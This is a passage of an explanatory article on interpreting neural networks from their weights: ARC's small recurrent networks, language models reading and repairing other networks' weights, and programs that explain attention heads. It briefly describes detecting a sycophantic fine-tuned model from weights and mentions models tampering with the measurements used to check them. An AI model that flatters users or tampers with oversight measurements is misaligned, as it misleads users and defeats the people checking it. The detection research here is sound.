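The more practical one compares the estimate's squared error with the computation it requires. The baseline is sampling. If a network with true accuracy p is run on n random inputs, the expected squared error of the measured accuracy is p(1 − p)/n. For the 432-weight network, p is 0.953, so with 10,000 inputs the expected squared error is 0.953 × 0.047 / 10,000, or about 0.0000045. Its square root is 0.0021, so the typical error is about 0.21 percentage points, compared with 85 points for the 10% guess.

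Sampling also takes little compute. One run of the 432-weight network on ten numbers takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million. To match sampling, a method has to get within about 0.21 points of the true accuracy using 29 million multiplications or fewer. With four times as many multiplications, it has to get within about 0.11 points.

Anyone who already knows the network's accuracy could cheat by writing down 95.3%, which takes no computation and is almost exactly right. To prevent this, ARC suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, and averaging the method's squared error over many altered networks. Retraining the network from different random starting points would be a better test, but it would take more compute.

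ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, if the method receives suitable advice about the network.

### Counting surprise in bits

The other criterion is surprise accounting, which ARC uses to decide whether it fully understands a network. An outcome with a 1 in 2 chance carries one bit of surprise, a 1 in 4 outcome carries two, and a 1 in 2,048 outcome carries eleven. If someone expects a network to guess at random between two answers and it gets 1,000 in a row right, that is 1,000 bits of surprise.

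A good explanation makes the network's success unsurprising, but the explanation may depend on coincidences in the weights. If it works only because two weights happen to be almost equal, finding that they are is also surprising. ARC therefore adds the surprise in the explanation to any surprise about the network's success that the explanation leaves.

The total surprise does not have to be zero, because training selects unusual weights from a vast number of possibilities, and those weights should contain some coincidences. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights, which roughly measures how far training had to narrow down the possibilities. That number is hard to determine exactly, but it can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

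ARC has worked mostly on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Three of them show how quickly these criteria become hard to meet.

### Ten weights

The smallest of the three has two hidden neurons and receives two numbers, so its task is to find the smaller one. ARC also built a version by hand that is always right. As code, it is:

```
def position_of_smaller(x0, x1):
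    p, q = relu(x0), relu(-x0)
    p, q = relu(q - p + x1), relu(p - q - x1)
    return 0 if p - q > q - p else 1
```

After the first number, p − q equals x0, whether x0 is positive or negative. After the second, p is the amount by which x1 exceeds x0, and q is the amount by which x0 exceeds x1. Only one of p and q can be above zero. For the input (3, 5), p is 2 and q is 0, so the function correctly returns position 0.

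The trained network has the same arrangement of positive and negative weights, but their sizes aren't exactly balanced. Because ReLU is made of two straight pieces, the difference between the network's two output scores is also made of straight pieces, which divide the plane of possible inputs into six wedges that meet at the origin. In each wedge, the answer depends only on the sign of a × x0 − b × x1, where a and b are positive numbers set by the weights.

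In four of the wedges, comparing a with b is enough to show that the network is always right. The other two lie along the diagonal, where x0 and x1 are close together. There the network would always be right only if a and b were exactly equal, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. As a result, the network switches answers along a line tilted very slightly away from the diagonal, and it is wrong about any point between that line and the diagonal. ARC's inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the share of a full turn between the two lines. That is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network.

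This took a few operations. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to do as well, since 10,000 runs would contain less than one mistake on average.

ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise in the argument:

- The signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1, account for 14 bits.
- The comparison of a with b in the four easy wedges accounts for 4.
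- The near-equality of a and b in the two remaining wedges accounts for about 11 each, or 22.

The calculation gives nearly the exact error rate, so almost no surprise is left over. ARC thinks training plausibly had to supply about 40 bits, because it probably had to make a and b nearly equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable claiming full understanding.

The argument checks the wedges one by one, which ARC calls "brute force". The number of such pieces can grow exponentially with the number of steps a recurrent network takes. Checking them all would soon take more computation than sampling and would involve more bits of surprise than the weights contain.

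### Thirty-two weights

The second network has four hidden neurons, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers again divided the inputs into pieces, but many of these pieces are approximately mirror images of one another, so they could check some and infer the rest. They made two estimates of the accuracy, which relied on these approximate symmetries to different degrees and so took different amounts of computation.

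The method is roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC says it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the ten-weight network. This is the largest AlgZoo network for which ARC makes that claim. The analysis also allowed a collaborator, Michael Sklar, to help find a hand-built network that does the same task with 99.99% accuracy.

### 432 weights

The third network has 16 hidden neurons and reads ten numbers, which is too many for checking piece by piece. ARC's researchers looked for neurons with a recognisable function instead. After rescaling, they found two that receive almost nothing from the other fourteen. With rounded weights, these two work like this:

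```
old_max, increase = 0, 0
for x in numbers:
    old_max, increase = (relu(old_max + increase),
                         relu(x - old_max - increase))
```

After each number, the two values add up to the largest number so far, or to zero if every number has been negative. For the list 3, 5, 4, the pair is (0, 3) after the first number, (3, 2) after the second and (5, 0) after the third. The network is repeatedly applying the opening section's formula for the larger of two numbers.

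Three more neurons build on this pair. One holds the largest number so far minus the latest number. Another holds the same difference but ignores the number just before the latest, and the third instead ignores the one before that. ARC calls these features leave-one-out maximums. They are useful because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and it then drops to the second-largest.

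ARC's researchers extended the idea into a hand-built network that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99% of the time.

| Weights in trained network | Numbers in the list | Accuracy of trained network | Accuracy of hand-built network | Mechanistic estimate for trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | 100% | Much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
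| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | None that is adequate |

In each case the hand-built network does the task better than the trained one. The researchers could also account for the trained network's accuracy in the two smaller cases, but not in the largest. There, the hand-built network uses 22 hidden neurons and the trained one has only 16, so the trained network can't simply be a noisy copy of the same design. It must combine or omit some of the features, and it makes almost five times as many mistakes.

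The five neurons that ARC could describe have few strong connections, while most of the other eleven are densely connected. The descriptions of the five are also approximate. Each neuron feeds into others and into itself at the next step, so the errors matter more for the more complicated neurons. Gross and colleagues had the same difficulty, and it remains even when no proof is required. An estimate, unlike a proof, doesn't have to assume that all the errors have the same sign, but it still has to get their typical combined effect right to within a fraction of a percentage point.

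ARC has posed an open challenge to estimate the 432-weight network's accuracy mechanistically, matching the squared error that sampling achieves with the same amount of computation. ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough. Fully understanding the network, by the standard of surprise accounting, would be even harder.

### Attempts by readers

At least two readers of ARC's post tried to interpret the 432-weight network and reported their progress in the comments. One fitted a formula to four neurons, including the three that ARC described as leave-one-out features. The formula expresses each neuron's activation as a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. It accounts for 99.2% of the variance in the activations, though only about 95% in some subsets.

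This would be an excellent fit by the standards of the work on modular addition, but the reader did not consider it a complete explanation. The formula describes what the neurons do, and the reader could only partly show how the weights produce that behavior. The analysis did not cover most of the other neurons, or how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number, which it has to output.

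Removing almost any neuron badly damaged the network's accuracy, so there was no small circuit to isolate. Martin Keane therefore simplified the inputs by setting all but the two largest numbers to zero. The network was always right on these inputs. Its hidden state moves along a spiral as the list goes on, and the output weights convert its place on the spiral into a position in the list. A smaller shift in the hidden state, about a quarter of the size, helps determine which of the two positions belongs to the second-largest number.

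Another participant asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane responded by working out which neurons are active at each step. Once that is known, one can drop the ReLUs and combine the remaining steps into a single table of weights. Each ordered pair of positions needs its own table, so a list of ten needs 90. Keane was unsure whether this met ARC's request, and the discussion does not include an estimate of the network's accuracy.

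The simplification makes that estimate hard to reach. If the network is always right when the eight smaller numbers are zero, its 4.7% error rate must come from those eight numbers. Keane's analysis explains only how the network succeeds when they are zero. Adding them back would change which neurons are active, and the 90 tables would no longer be enough.

By October 2026 nobody appears to have published a solution. Progress has instead come on wide networks with random, untrained weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method called cumulant propagation, which calculates how the weights transform the distribution of inputs using cumulants, a family of statistics that begins with the mean and the variance. It estimates the expected loss more accurately than sampling does with the same number of arithmetic operations.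 The advantage in running time may be smaller, because a small fraction of the operations takes up most of the time.

This shows that a mechanistic method can beat sampling on networks too complicated to check piece by piece. But random weights have no trained structure, and in a wide network many small random effects average out. The 432-weight network is narrow, and its accuracy depends on how training arranged its weights. The paper conjectures that mechanistic methods can match any other way of estimating, but only if they are also given a history of how training or selection produced the weights.

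### Whether the standard is too strict

Some researchers doubt that explanations should have to meet standards like these. One early reader of the causal scrubbing post worried that its standard for what counts as a circuit was too strict. Shlegeris expects that nobody will produce very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy examples, so he no longer considers measures of faithfulness very important. He would judge work on a model's internals by whether it helps with a practical task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to check on it.

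There is also little reason to want an accuracy figure from an explanation, since anyone can quickly measure these networks' accuracy. Someone who wants to know what method a network uses may be satisfied with an account of the five neurons and the running maximum.

ARC replies that the field has worked too little on fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding very complex ones. Large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC thinks anyone who hopes to understand such a model completely will practically have to be able to understand these networks first. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a language model may do the same task by a different and perhaps more orderly method. Part of the difficulty with the 432-weight network may also be that training had to fit the task into so few neurons, since the modular addition transformer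 is far larger and much better understood.

ARC's stronger argument is about failures too rare to measure. If a network fails on one input in a million, 10,000 test runs have only about a 1% chance of including a failure. A method that deduces error rates from the weights doesn't need to observe a failure, and the ten-weight network shows how efficient such a method can be. ARC says it cares more about this use than about understanding for its own sake, and that even partial success could be valuable. It therefore concentrates on doing as well as sampling, which it considers easier than full understanding.

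An estimate of this kind need not be readable. ARC wants an algorithm that can produce estimates for any network, and it regards the neuron-by-neuron analysis of the 432-weight network mainly as a warm-up. It calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". Someone could therefore meet ARC's challenge with a long calculation that no person could follow, without producing a readable program for the 432-weight network.

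## AI systems as the reverse engineers

People working by hand have not managed to explain the accuracy of a network with 432 weights, so AI systems may have to analyze much larger networks. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) asked why researchers don't train a model to turn weights into an interpretation, since the weights and architecture determine everything a network does. Baker's decompiler was one such attempt, trained on many thousands of example networks. In November 2026, several researchers instead tried general-purpose language models that had no special training in reading weights.

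This work began with *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post published on 2 November by Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh and two colleagues. In their experiments, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, read, repaired and wrote the weights of other networks without gradient training, the step-by-step adjustment that normally sets weights. The researchers call this weight-space programming. Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* reports that they also released complete logs, including the prompts, answers and edited networks.

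The same month, *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated all eight of their experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic. A language model can succeed in such an experiment without understanding much, by recognising a familiar kind of network, repairing a fault by overriding whatever caused it, or writing a new network that does the same task. Reverse engineering requires explaining how the existing network gets its results.

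### Weights as text

In the simplest setup, the researcher prints the weights as rows of numbers and pastes them into the prompt. Each row lists the weights from one input to every neuron in the next layer. Numbers use up a lot of tokens. Kundu measured the cost for a network of 13,586 weights:

| How each weight is written | Tokens for the network | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Three decimal places | 62,900 | 4.63 |
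| Two decimal places | 62,600 | 4.61 |
| Whole number of thousandths | 35,800 | 2.63 |
| Whole number of hundredths | 35,500 | 2.61 |

Dropping a decimal place saves almost no tokens, but writing −0.180 as −180 saves 43% and loses no precision. In that format, ARC's 432-weight network would take about 1,100 tokens and the modular addition transformer about 600,000. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model with about 750 million weights, would take 2 billion. Sending it once would cost nearly $8,000 at the prices Kundu paid, and it would be far too long to read in one go. Claude therefore analysed larger networks by writing code in a Python session that held the weights as arrays.

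### The original experiments and the replication

Takehi and colleagues reported one to four attempts for most experiments. According to Kundu, their post gives no grading rules and no controls to show whether Astra was reading the weights or guessing. Kundu wrote down the grading rules before the first call of each experiment and usually made three to five attempts per network. He also included untrained networks, for which any confident answer would be a guess. Other tests used copies of the trained networks with their hidden neurons reordered, which leaves the function unchanged.

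| Task | GPT-6 Astra (Takehi and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Kundu) | What a success involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 4 of 4 games | 3 of 4 games | Recognising |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 3 of 3 shapes | 2 of 3 shapes | Recognising |
| Name the language of a text model | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts | Recognising |
| Pick the model that agrees with the user, from weights alone | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts | Recognising |
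| Find the heads that copy repeated text | Exact in 3 of 3 models | Included in 15 of 15 attempts | Explaining a part |
| Fix a network stuck in bad behaviour | 100% success afterwards | Up to 100% in one game, 86% in another | Repairing |
| Write a game-playing network, untested | Beat briefly trained networks in 3 of 3 games | Beat briefly trained networks in 4 of 5 games | Matching |
| Write a Go network, untested | Beat two small trained networks | Beat two small trained networks | Matching |
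| Raise a small language model's maths score | 7.9% to 48.1% | 6.7% to 58.1% | Repairing |

The table does not rank the two models, because Kundu trained his own networks, mostly for different games. Only the last row uses the same network, benchmark and sampling settings in both studies. None of the tasks requires a readable program for a whole network or an estimate of its accuracy, so they are all less demanding than the manual work on modular addition or ARC's challenge.

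### Recognising what a network was trained for

Kundu trained four networks to play Atari games. Each reads the 128 bytes of the console's memory and chooses one of 18 joystick actions, so all four have the same shape. Kundu gave Claude each network's weights and asked which game it plays, without listing candidates. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts: five of five for Pong and for Freeway, four of five for Breakout, and none of five for Ms. Pac-Man.

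The correct answers combined two kinds of evidence. The output weights show which actions a network is more likely to choose. In Freeway, where the player moves a chicken up the screen and across a road, every action that includes "up" had a large positive bias. The first layer shows which bytes of memory matter, because the weights from those bytes are unusually large. Claude's choice of important bytes agreed almost exactly with Kundu's calculation. Claude then matched these bytes to published lists of what each one stores. In Breakout, for example, byte 99 holds the ball's horizontal position.

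The prompt did not include those lists, so Claude was recalling them from its training data. It also picked out the prominent bytes for Ms. Pac-Man, but recalled no matching list and guessed wrong every time. Kundu counts finding the bytes as reading weights and naming them as recall. Astra's task was easier in one respect. Ahmed (2026) points out in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that the original prompt labelled each input channel, for instance as the player, moving objects or obstacles.

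Kundu's next test went badly, partly because of his own mistake. He took four networks for simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and added unused inputs and actions so that Claude could not identify the task from the network's shape. But the padded networks had eight inputs and four actions, the same as LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. When Kundu changed the shape to ten inputs and five actions, Claude named a different benchmark with that shape in 21 of 28 attempts.

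The weights contained enough information to do better. In the second version, the seven responses that mentioned that some inputs might be padding all named the right task, and the other 21 were all wrong. In the first version, the padding made pairs of actions in the pole-balancing network nearly identical. Claude reported this pattern every time and attributed it to the spacecraft's two side engines.

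Claude gave similar default answers for other networks. Three small image generators drew circles, squares or triangles, and Claude described every circle generator as drawing handwritten digits, a very common choice of training data for small networks. In one response, Claude noted that the strongest neurons seemed to trace a ring but still answered "digits". For the text models, each trained on Python code, romanised Japanese or English, Claude answered "English" all 15 times, so its five correct answers are not evidence that it could read the networks.

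### An audit with rearranged labels

Ahmed examined this tendency more directly, also with Claude Opus 5.5. He trained image classifiers of about 125,000 weights and gave Claude every weight as text, with no tools and no way to run the network. One group was trained on CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the standard class order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles and the other six for animals. Claude named CIFAR-10 for two of these networks, with 90% and 92% confidence, and correctly cited as evidence that the output weights separate the four vehicle outputs from the rest.

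Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 without changing what the network had learned. Claude found that those four belonged together, but it still gave the outputs their standard names. It called output 2 a bird, for example, when that output now stood for aeroplanes. If Claude had worked out the classes from the features that feed each output, the move would have made no difference.

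In another control, Ahmed scrambled the values within each table of weights, which reduced the network's accuracy to 7.8%, no better than chance. Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. It gave the same answer for three networks that classify photographs of fast food. It also described a 99.57% accurate satellite-image network as a classifier of animal photographs, and gave the name "frog" to the output favoured by a feature that responds most strongly to trees.

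Claude was much better at calculations that involve only a small part of the network. Ahmed had stopped one network after three training updates, and Claude inferred from its weights that there had been about three. Claude used the network's running averages of its activations. By default, the training software moves each average a tenth of the way towards the latest value at every update. The starting value is known, and after three updates about 73% of it (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) is left.

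Ahmed found no sign that Claude followed the computation through the middle of a network. According to its responses, Claude read the first and last layers closely and sampled the rest, and several of its claims based on partial tracing were wrong. He concludes that Claude reads networks by combining local arithmetic with memories of familiar datasets. But he ran most conditions only once and did not test Astra, so the audit cannot show that the original results were guesses.

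### Finding circuits in a language model

Claude did follow connections between layers when it had a Python session. Kundu removed the input and output tables from his three text models, leaving each model with four layers of six attention heads and about 7.1 million weights. Without those tables, nobody could tell which character was which or run the model on text. Claude worked as an agent for up to 40 steps, writing code, seeing the result and choosing what to do next. It had to name the language each model was trained on and find any induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the same text.

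Claude answered "English" all 15 times when asked for the language. It did far better at finding induction heads. To find the right answer, Kundu had run the full models on random characters repeated twice and measured how much attention each head paid to the character that followed the current character's earlier occurrence. One head per model exceeded his threshold of 0.3. Claude included that head in all 15 attempts, and every head it named had a higher measured score than every head it left out.

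Claude worked much as a specialist would. For each head, it multiplied weight tables to get one table for where the head attends and another for what it copies. It then multiplied tables from different layers to search for later heads whose attention depends on an earlier head's output, and compared the strength of each connection with that of random tables. An induction head depends on this kind of connection to a head that records the preceding character.

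This is the strongest evidence that a language model can explain part of a trained network from its weights, since Claude had to identify a particular head using only the weights, and a separate measurement confirmed its choice. But in two of the models Claude also named heads that copy only weakly, with scores between 0.03 and 0.19. It never found the Python model's strongest head for recording the previous character, which is in the third layer. Claude had assumed that such heads must be in the first.

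The whole analysis is also a known procedure applied to a known circuit. Elhage and colleagues published the method in 2021, and in every attempt Claude used their technical term for the connection between heads, though the prompt didn't mention it. The result shows that Claude can recognise an induction head in unfamiliar weights, but it gives little indication of how Claude would do on a circuit nobody has described.

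### Which model agrees with the user

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, and developers would like to detect this without having to think of the right test questions. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of copies of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google. In each pair, one model learned to answer questions correctly and the other learned to repeat the user's suggested answer. Claude had to identify the sycophantic model in each pair.

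Astra had failed at this in all four attempts with the weights alone, but Claude succeeded in all six. Claude measured how strongly each head copies answer labels such as "A" or "3", and reasoned that the model whose late heads copied them more strongly was probably repeating the user. This calculation needs a table that links the model's internal vectors to words. Kundu gave Claude the table but does not know whether Astra had it. Claude's two attempts on each pair gave nearly the same answer, so they are better counted as one. By that count, Claude was right on all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

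The task was probably easier than detecting sycophancy in an ordinary model. The honest models were no better than chance on the multiple-choice questions, so Claude only had to distinguish a model that copies labels from one that doesn't.

Claude also had to say where in the network the difference was. The heads it named from the weights failed Kundu's test, which required a head to pay much more attention to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model. The test could not settle whether Claude had named the right heads, because Claude's claims were about what the heads copy and the test measured only where they attend. Claude can therefore pick the right model without anyone having confirmed the location it gives. In a second round, Claude could see the attention patterns for prompts that it wrote itself. It again picked the right model all six times, and the heads it named now passed,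 each ranking first or second out of 72 on the test's measure.

### Repairs that replace the network

In MountainCar, a car has to get out of a valley, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it must rock back and forth to build up speed. Kundu trained a network with a misleading reward until it always pushed the car right, and it failed in all 1,024 test runs. Claude received the weights, the game's source code and a record of one failed run, and had to return a list of edits without testing them.

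All five attempts worked, with success rates between 99.9% and 100%. The diagnoses were correct as well. One noted that the output layer was biased so strongly that "right" always won, and that the engine's force of 0.001 could not overcome gravity of 0.0025. But none of the edits corrected the decision-making that the network had learned. Each one turned a hidden neuron into a detector for the direction of movement and connected it to the output strongly enough to decide every action. The repaired network follows a rule that fits on one line:

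`def push(velocity): return "right" if velocity > 0 else "left"`

Four of the five edits completely disconnected the other neurons. The fifth, which changed only 1.5% of the weights, left them connected but outweighed their contributions.

Kundu's second test case was a LunarLander network that made the lander hover and never land. Claude correctly diagnosed that the network kept the lander's vertical speed at zero and almost ignored its height. Kundu checked this on the recorded run, where one extra unit of vertical speed shifted the score for firing the main engine by 27.7, about 14 times as much as one extra unit of height did. A diagnosis like this is a small piece of explanation because it makes a testable claim about how the network decides.

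The repair did not build on that diagnosis. In every attempt, Claude rebuilt from memory a landing program that comes with the game's software, which the prompt mentioned in only one line. The best edit landed the craft between the flags in 85.6% of runs, compared with 80.3% for the original program. Converting a program full of if-statements into weights without testing the result takes considerable skill, but Claude would have needed to know very little about the old network to do it.

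Astra's repair of a car that stalled on a ramp left more of the driving to the original network. Astra changed 3.5% of the network's 171,664 weights to add a separate path that gets the car over the ramp. The path then switches off, and the trained network continues driving.

### Networks written from scratch

Takehi and colleagues also had Astra write networks for games from only the rules and source code. This is the opposite of reverse engineering because the program comes first and the weights follow from it, as with Tracr, the compiler that turns RASP programs into transformers. Whoever wrote the weights can therefore say exactly what they do.

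Kundu gave Claude a template with every weight set to zero and asked for a complete network in one reply. For balancing a pole on a cart, Claude used six nonzero numbers out of 4,610. They implement a standard formula from control theory:

```
def push_right(position, speed, angle, spin):
    return 1.0*position + 1.7*speed + 19*angle + 3.5*spin > 0
```

If the cart is stationary 0.2 left of centre, and the pole is leaning right by 0.05 but swinging back at 0.1, the sum is −0.2 + 0 + 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.4, so the network pushes the cart right. The network got the maximum score in every game.

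Claude's other networks also implemented known methods. The one for Breakout steers the paddle towards the ball, using memory addresses that Claude recalled. Claude's best attempt scored 51.2, against 27.5 for a network trained on ten million steps of play. Claude did worse than trained networks when it had no good formula. In Acrobot, which requires swinging up a two-part arm, one attempt ran out of tokens before answering, and the other two did worse than a network trained for only 100,000 steps.

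The results improved when Claude could test its network a few times before submitting it. With up to 25 rounds of feedback, its LunarLander network moved away from the recalled landing program and outperformed it. In Breakout, Claude worked out from recorded play which bytes gave the ball's direction, and scored 184.7 and 92.1 in two attempts. But with only five rounds, Claude discovered an error in the last one and had to submit a correction it could not test. The resulting network never served the ball.

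The most original thing Claude built in these experiments is a network that plays Go on a 9×9 board. Between 1% and 2% of its 1.48 million weights are nonzero, and Claude wrote code that set them layer by layer. The layers pass along the positions of the stones and a score for each possible move, and individual neurons add bonuses to the scores. One kind of neuron detects enemy chains that are about to be captured because they have only one adjacent empty point left. It computes ReLU(2 − L), where L is the number of empty points adjacent to the chain. The result is 1 when L is 1 and 0 when L is larger.

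The first time it was run, the network won 94% and 88% of its games against two small trained networks, and 85% against a trained network of its own size. These opponents were weak. A simple bot that captures when it can and otherwise plays almost at random won 42% of its games against the largest of them. That opponent had trained on 0.7 million games, while Astra's opponent of the same size had trained on 20 million.

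### Two repairs for the same fault

The improvement of Qwen3.5-0.8B attracted the most attention. The model reasons in writing before it answers, and it often gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches its limit of 32,768 tokens. This happened on 93% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths questions, so the model scored only 7.9%. Astra could inspect the weights and run up to 50 rounds of tests on practice problems. It traced the looping to one direction in the model's internal vectors, which MLP layers 15 and 19 write to, and removed that direction from 64 columns of weights in each layer. Each column has 1,024 weights, so the edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The score rose to 48.1%. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that the successful session took about 20.3 hours.

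Kundu repeated the experiment with the same model and settings, and Claude found a different repair. It edited the final step, where the model turns its last vector into scores for the next token, and left the middle layers unchanged. The edit multiplied all the scores by 0.68, or by 0.6 in runs with smaller budgets. It also lowered the score of "Wait", the word that usually began another repetition, and raised the score of the marker that ends the model's reasoning.

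Multiplying all the scores by a constant has a familiar effect. A language model divides its scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities, and a higher temperature makes its choices more random. Suppose one token's score is 3 points above another's. At the temperature of 0.6 used here, the first token is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the second. If both scores are first multiplied by 0.6, the ratio falls to e³, or about 20, just as it would at a temperature of 1. The edit also strengthens a penalty on tokens that have already appeared. Kundu therefore tested the rescaling on its own:

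| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | School maths (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) | MATH-500 answers that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 6.7% | 11.6% | 22.2% | 93.3% |
| Scores multiplied by 0.68, nothing else | 20.9% | 39.4% | 52.2% | 79.0% |
| Claude's full edit | 58.1% | 68.2% | 54.2% | 32.7% |
| Astra's edit, as Takehi and colleagues report it | 48.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |

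Across Claude's three runs, the rescaling accounts for about a third of the gain on MATH-500, about half of the gain on school maths and nearly all of the gain on instructions. Changing a setting would have produced that part of the gain without editing the weights. The rest of the edit, a change to particular tokens, added between 29 and 37 points on MATH-500.

Neither edit taught the model any mathematics. In Kundu's tests, every MATH-500 answer that the unedited model finished was correct. Both studies tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, but neither found an edit that helped. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report, Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra could not be traced to a single local fault.

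Two different edits stop the looping, so a higher score isn't enough to identify its cause. Astra's edit is better evidence about the cause because it works like an ablation. Removing the direction largely removed the behaviour, so the direction matters, but the edit doesn't show what the direction represents or why the model starts to repeat itself. Claude's edit makes repetition less likely whatever its cause. Claude considered removing an internal direction but rejected the idea because the difference it could measure between looping and finished answers also reflected how hard the problems were.

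Claude may also have had more help than Astra, since Kundu's practice tool returned average activations from every layer as well as the model's answers. Astra's edits barely worked with 10 or 25 test rounds, reaching 12.3% and 14.1%, while Claude reached 51.4% with 10. Both studies had only one run for each budget, so it's unclear whether that difference comes from the models, the tools or luck.

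### Telling reading from recall

Fazl Barez, the Oxford researcher who led the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, was not involved in either study. He told the Hindustan Times that Astra's abilities probably emerged only because its training data included earlier experiments in which people had done the same thing. The replication largely supports this for Claude, which recalled memory maps, control formulas, a landing program and a method for finding induction heads. The results still have value, since human experts also rely on published methods. But the aim is to understand networks that nobody has understood yet, and a test that Claude can pass by recall gives little evidence of whether it can do that.

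Some controls are much better than others at exposing recall. Claude described all ten of Kundu's untrained networks as untrained, so it does not invent a purpose for every list of numbers. Reordering the hidden neurons tested very little, because each row keeps the same values and Claude mostly reads row by row. Kundu suggests rearranging the inputs instead and telling the reader that they have been rearranged. Ahmed's control uses the same principle but rearranges the outputs, and it separated the pattern Claude had found in the weights from the names it had remembered.

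Fixed grading rules have limits as well. Kundu's rule for the image generators accepted "ring" as correct for a circle, so describing a handwritten zero as ring-like earned a point. A second test compared Claude's drawings with a circle, a square and a triangle, and had no option for "none of these". It passed all 15 drawings, including a digit 2 and a digit 3. Repeated attempts also added less evidence than they might have, since four of the five MountainCar repairs were practically identical.

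Another way to rule out recall is to train a language model to process weights, using a new target network at every training step so that it cannot memorise one. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) did this with Qwen 2.5 3B, which has about three billion weights. The model's accuracy still stuck at 45%, because it had found a shortcut that let it answer some questions without processing the weight tables.

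The researchers then split the computation into separate steps. Ahmed explains that ordinary code carried out the operations that involve no weights. The language model then simulated small transformers with 99.0% accuracy, working out from their weights what they would compute. It had not seen these transformers before, so it could hardly have relied on memory. Running the transformers gives the same results, so the accuracy figure doesn't measure how well the model can explain them. Kabra and colleagues used the simulation to establish that a language model can extract usable information from weights before they ask it whether anything in those weights looks dangerous.

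## Replacing parts of language models with code

A language model that analyses another network can also write its explanation as a program, which researchers can check with a replacement test. Several groups have tried replacing language models, or parts of them, with code, counts of word sequences, or a second network whose parts are easier to label. The percentages they report are easy to misread.

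### Python programs for attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write a Python program for every attention head in four transformers. GPT-2 small (144 heads), TinyLlama-1.1B (704) and Llama-3B (672) predict the next token. BERT-base (144) fills in missing words, so its heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

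The programs describe attention patterns. A head's pattern for a text is a table of its attention proportions, with one row and one column per token. A program receives only the text and has to return this table. For each head, the researchers:

1. ran the model on simple children's stories from a dataset called TinyStories and recorded the head's tables;
2. put the largest 2.5% of the proportions into a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, as a list of token pairs with a number for each;
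3. asked Claude for a function that produces similar tables, with access to Python libraries for arithmetic and grammar;
4. scored each function against the real tables, giving zero to any that did not run;
5. showed Claude the sentences on which the best function did best and worst, asked for one revision, and kept whichever version scored higher on held-out stories.

This gave 1,664 programs, one per head, from fewer than 4,000 candidates. The total cost was about $150.

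Some of the programs can be very short. Many heads attend almost entirely to the first token, whatever the text, and a few lines describe that:

```
def attend_to_first(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    return [[1] + [0] * (n - 1) for _ in range(n)]
```

The score, called intersection over union, compares the two tables entry by entry:

overlap = sum of min(real, program) / sum of max(real, program)

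Suppose a text has two tokens, "She" and "smiled", and the program above stands in for a head that mostly attends to the first token:

| Row | Real table | Program's table |
|---|---|---|
| "She" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "smiled" | 0.7, 0.3 | 1, 0 |

The smaller values in each position are 1, 0, 0.7 and 0, which add up to 1.7. The larger ones are 1, 0, 1 and 0.3, which add up to 2.3. The overlap is 1.7 / 2.3, or 74%.

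Because every row adds up to 1, a program that puts a share d of the total attention in the wrong place has an overlap score of (1 − d) / (1 + d). In the example, the program misplaces 0.3 out of a total of 2, so d is 15%. An overlap of 79% means that about 12% of the attention is in the wrong place, and an overlap of 60% means that 25% is.

### Programs that fit the wrong head

After writing a program for each head, Hayes and colleagues tried every program in a model's library on every head in that model and kept the best match. The average overlaps were:

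| Model | Program written for the head | Best program in the library, from the appendix | Best program in the library, from the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46% | 61% | 69% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 28% | 67% | 74% |
| Llama-3B | not reported | not reported | 79% |

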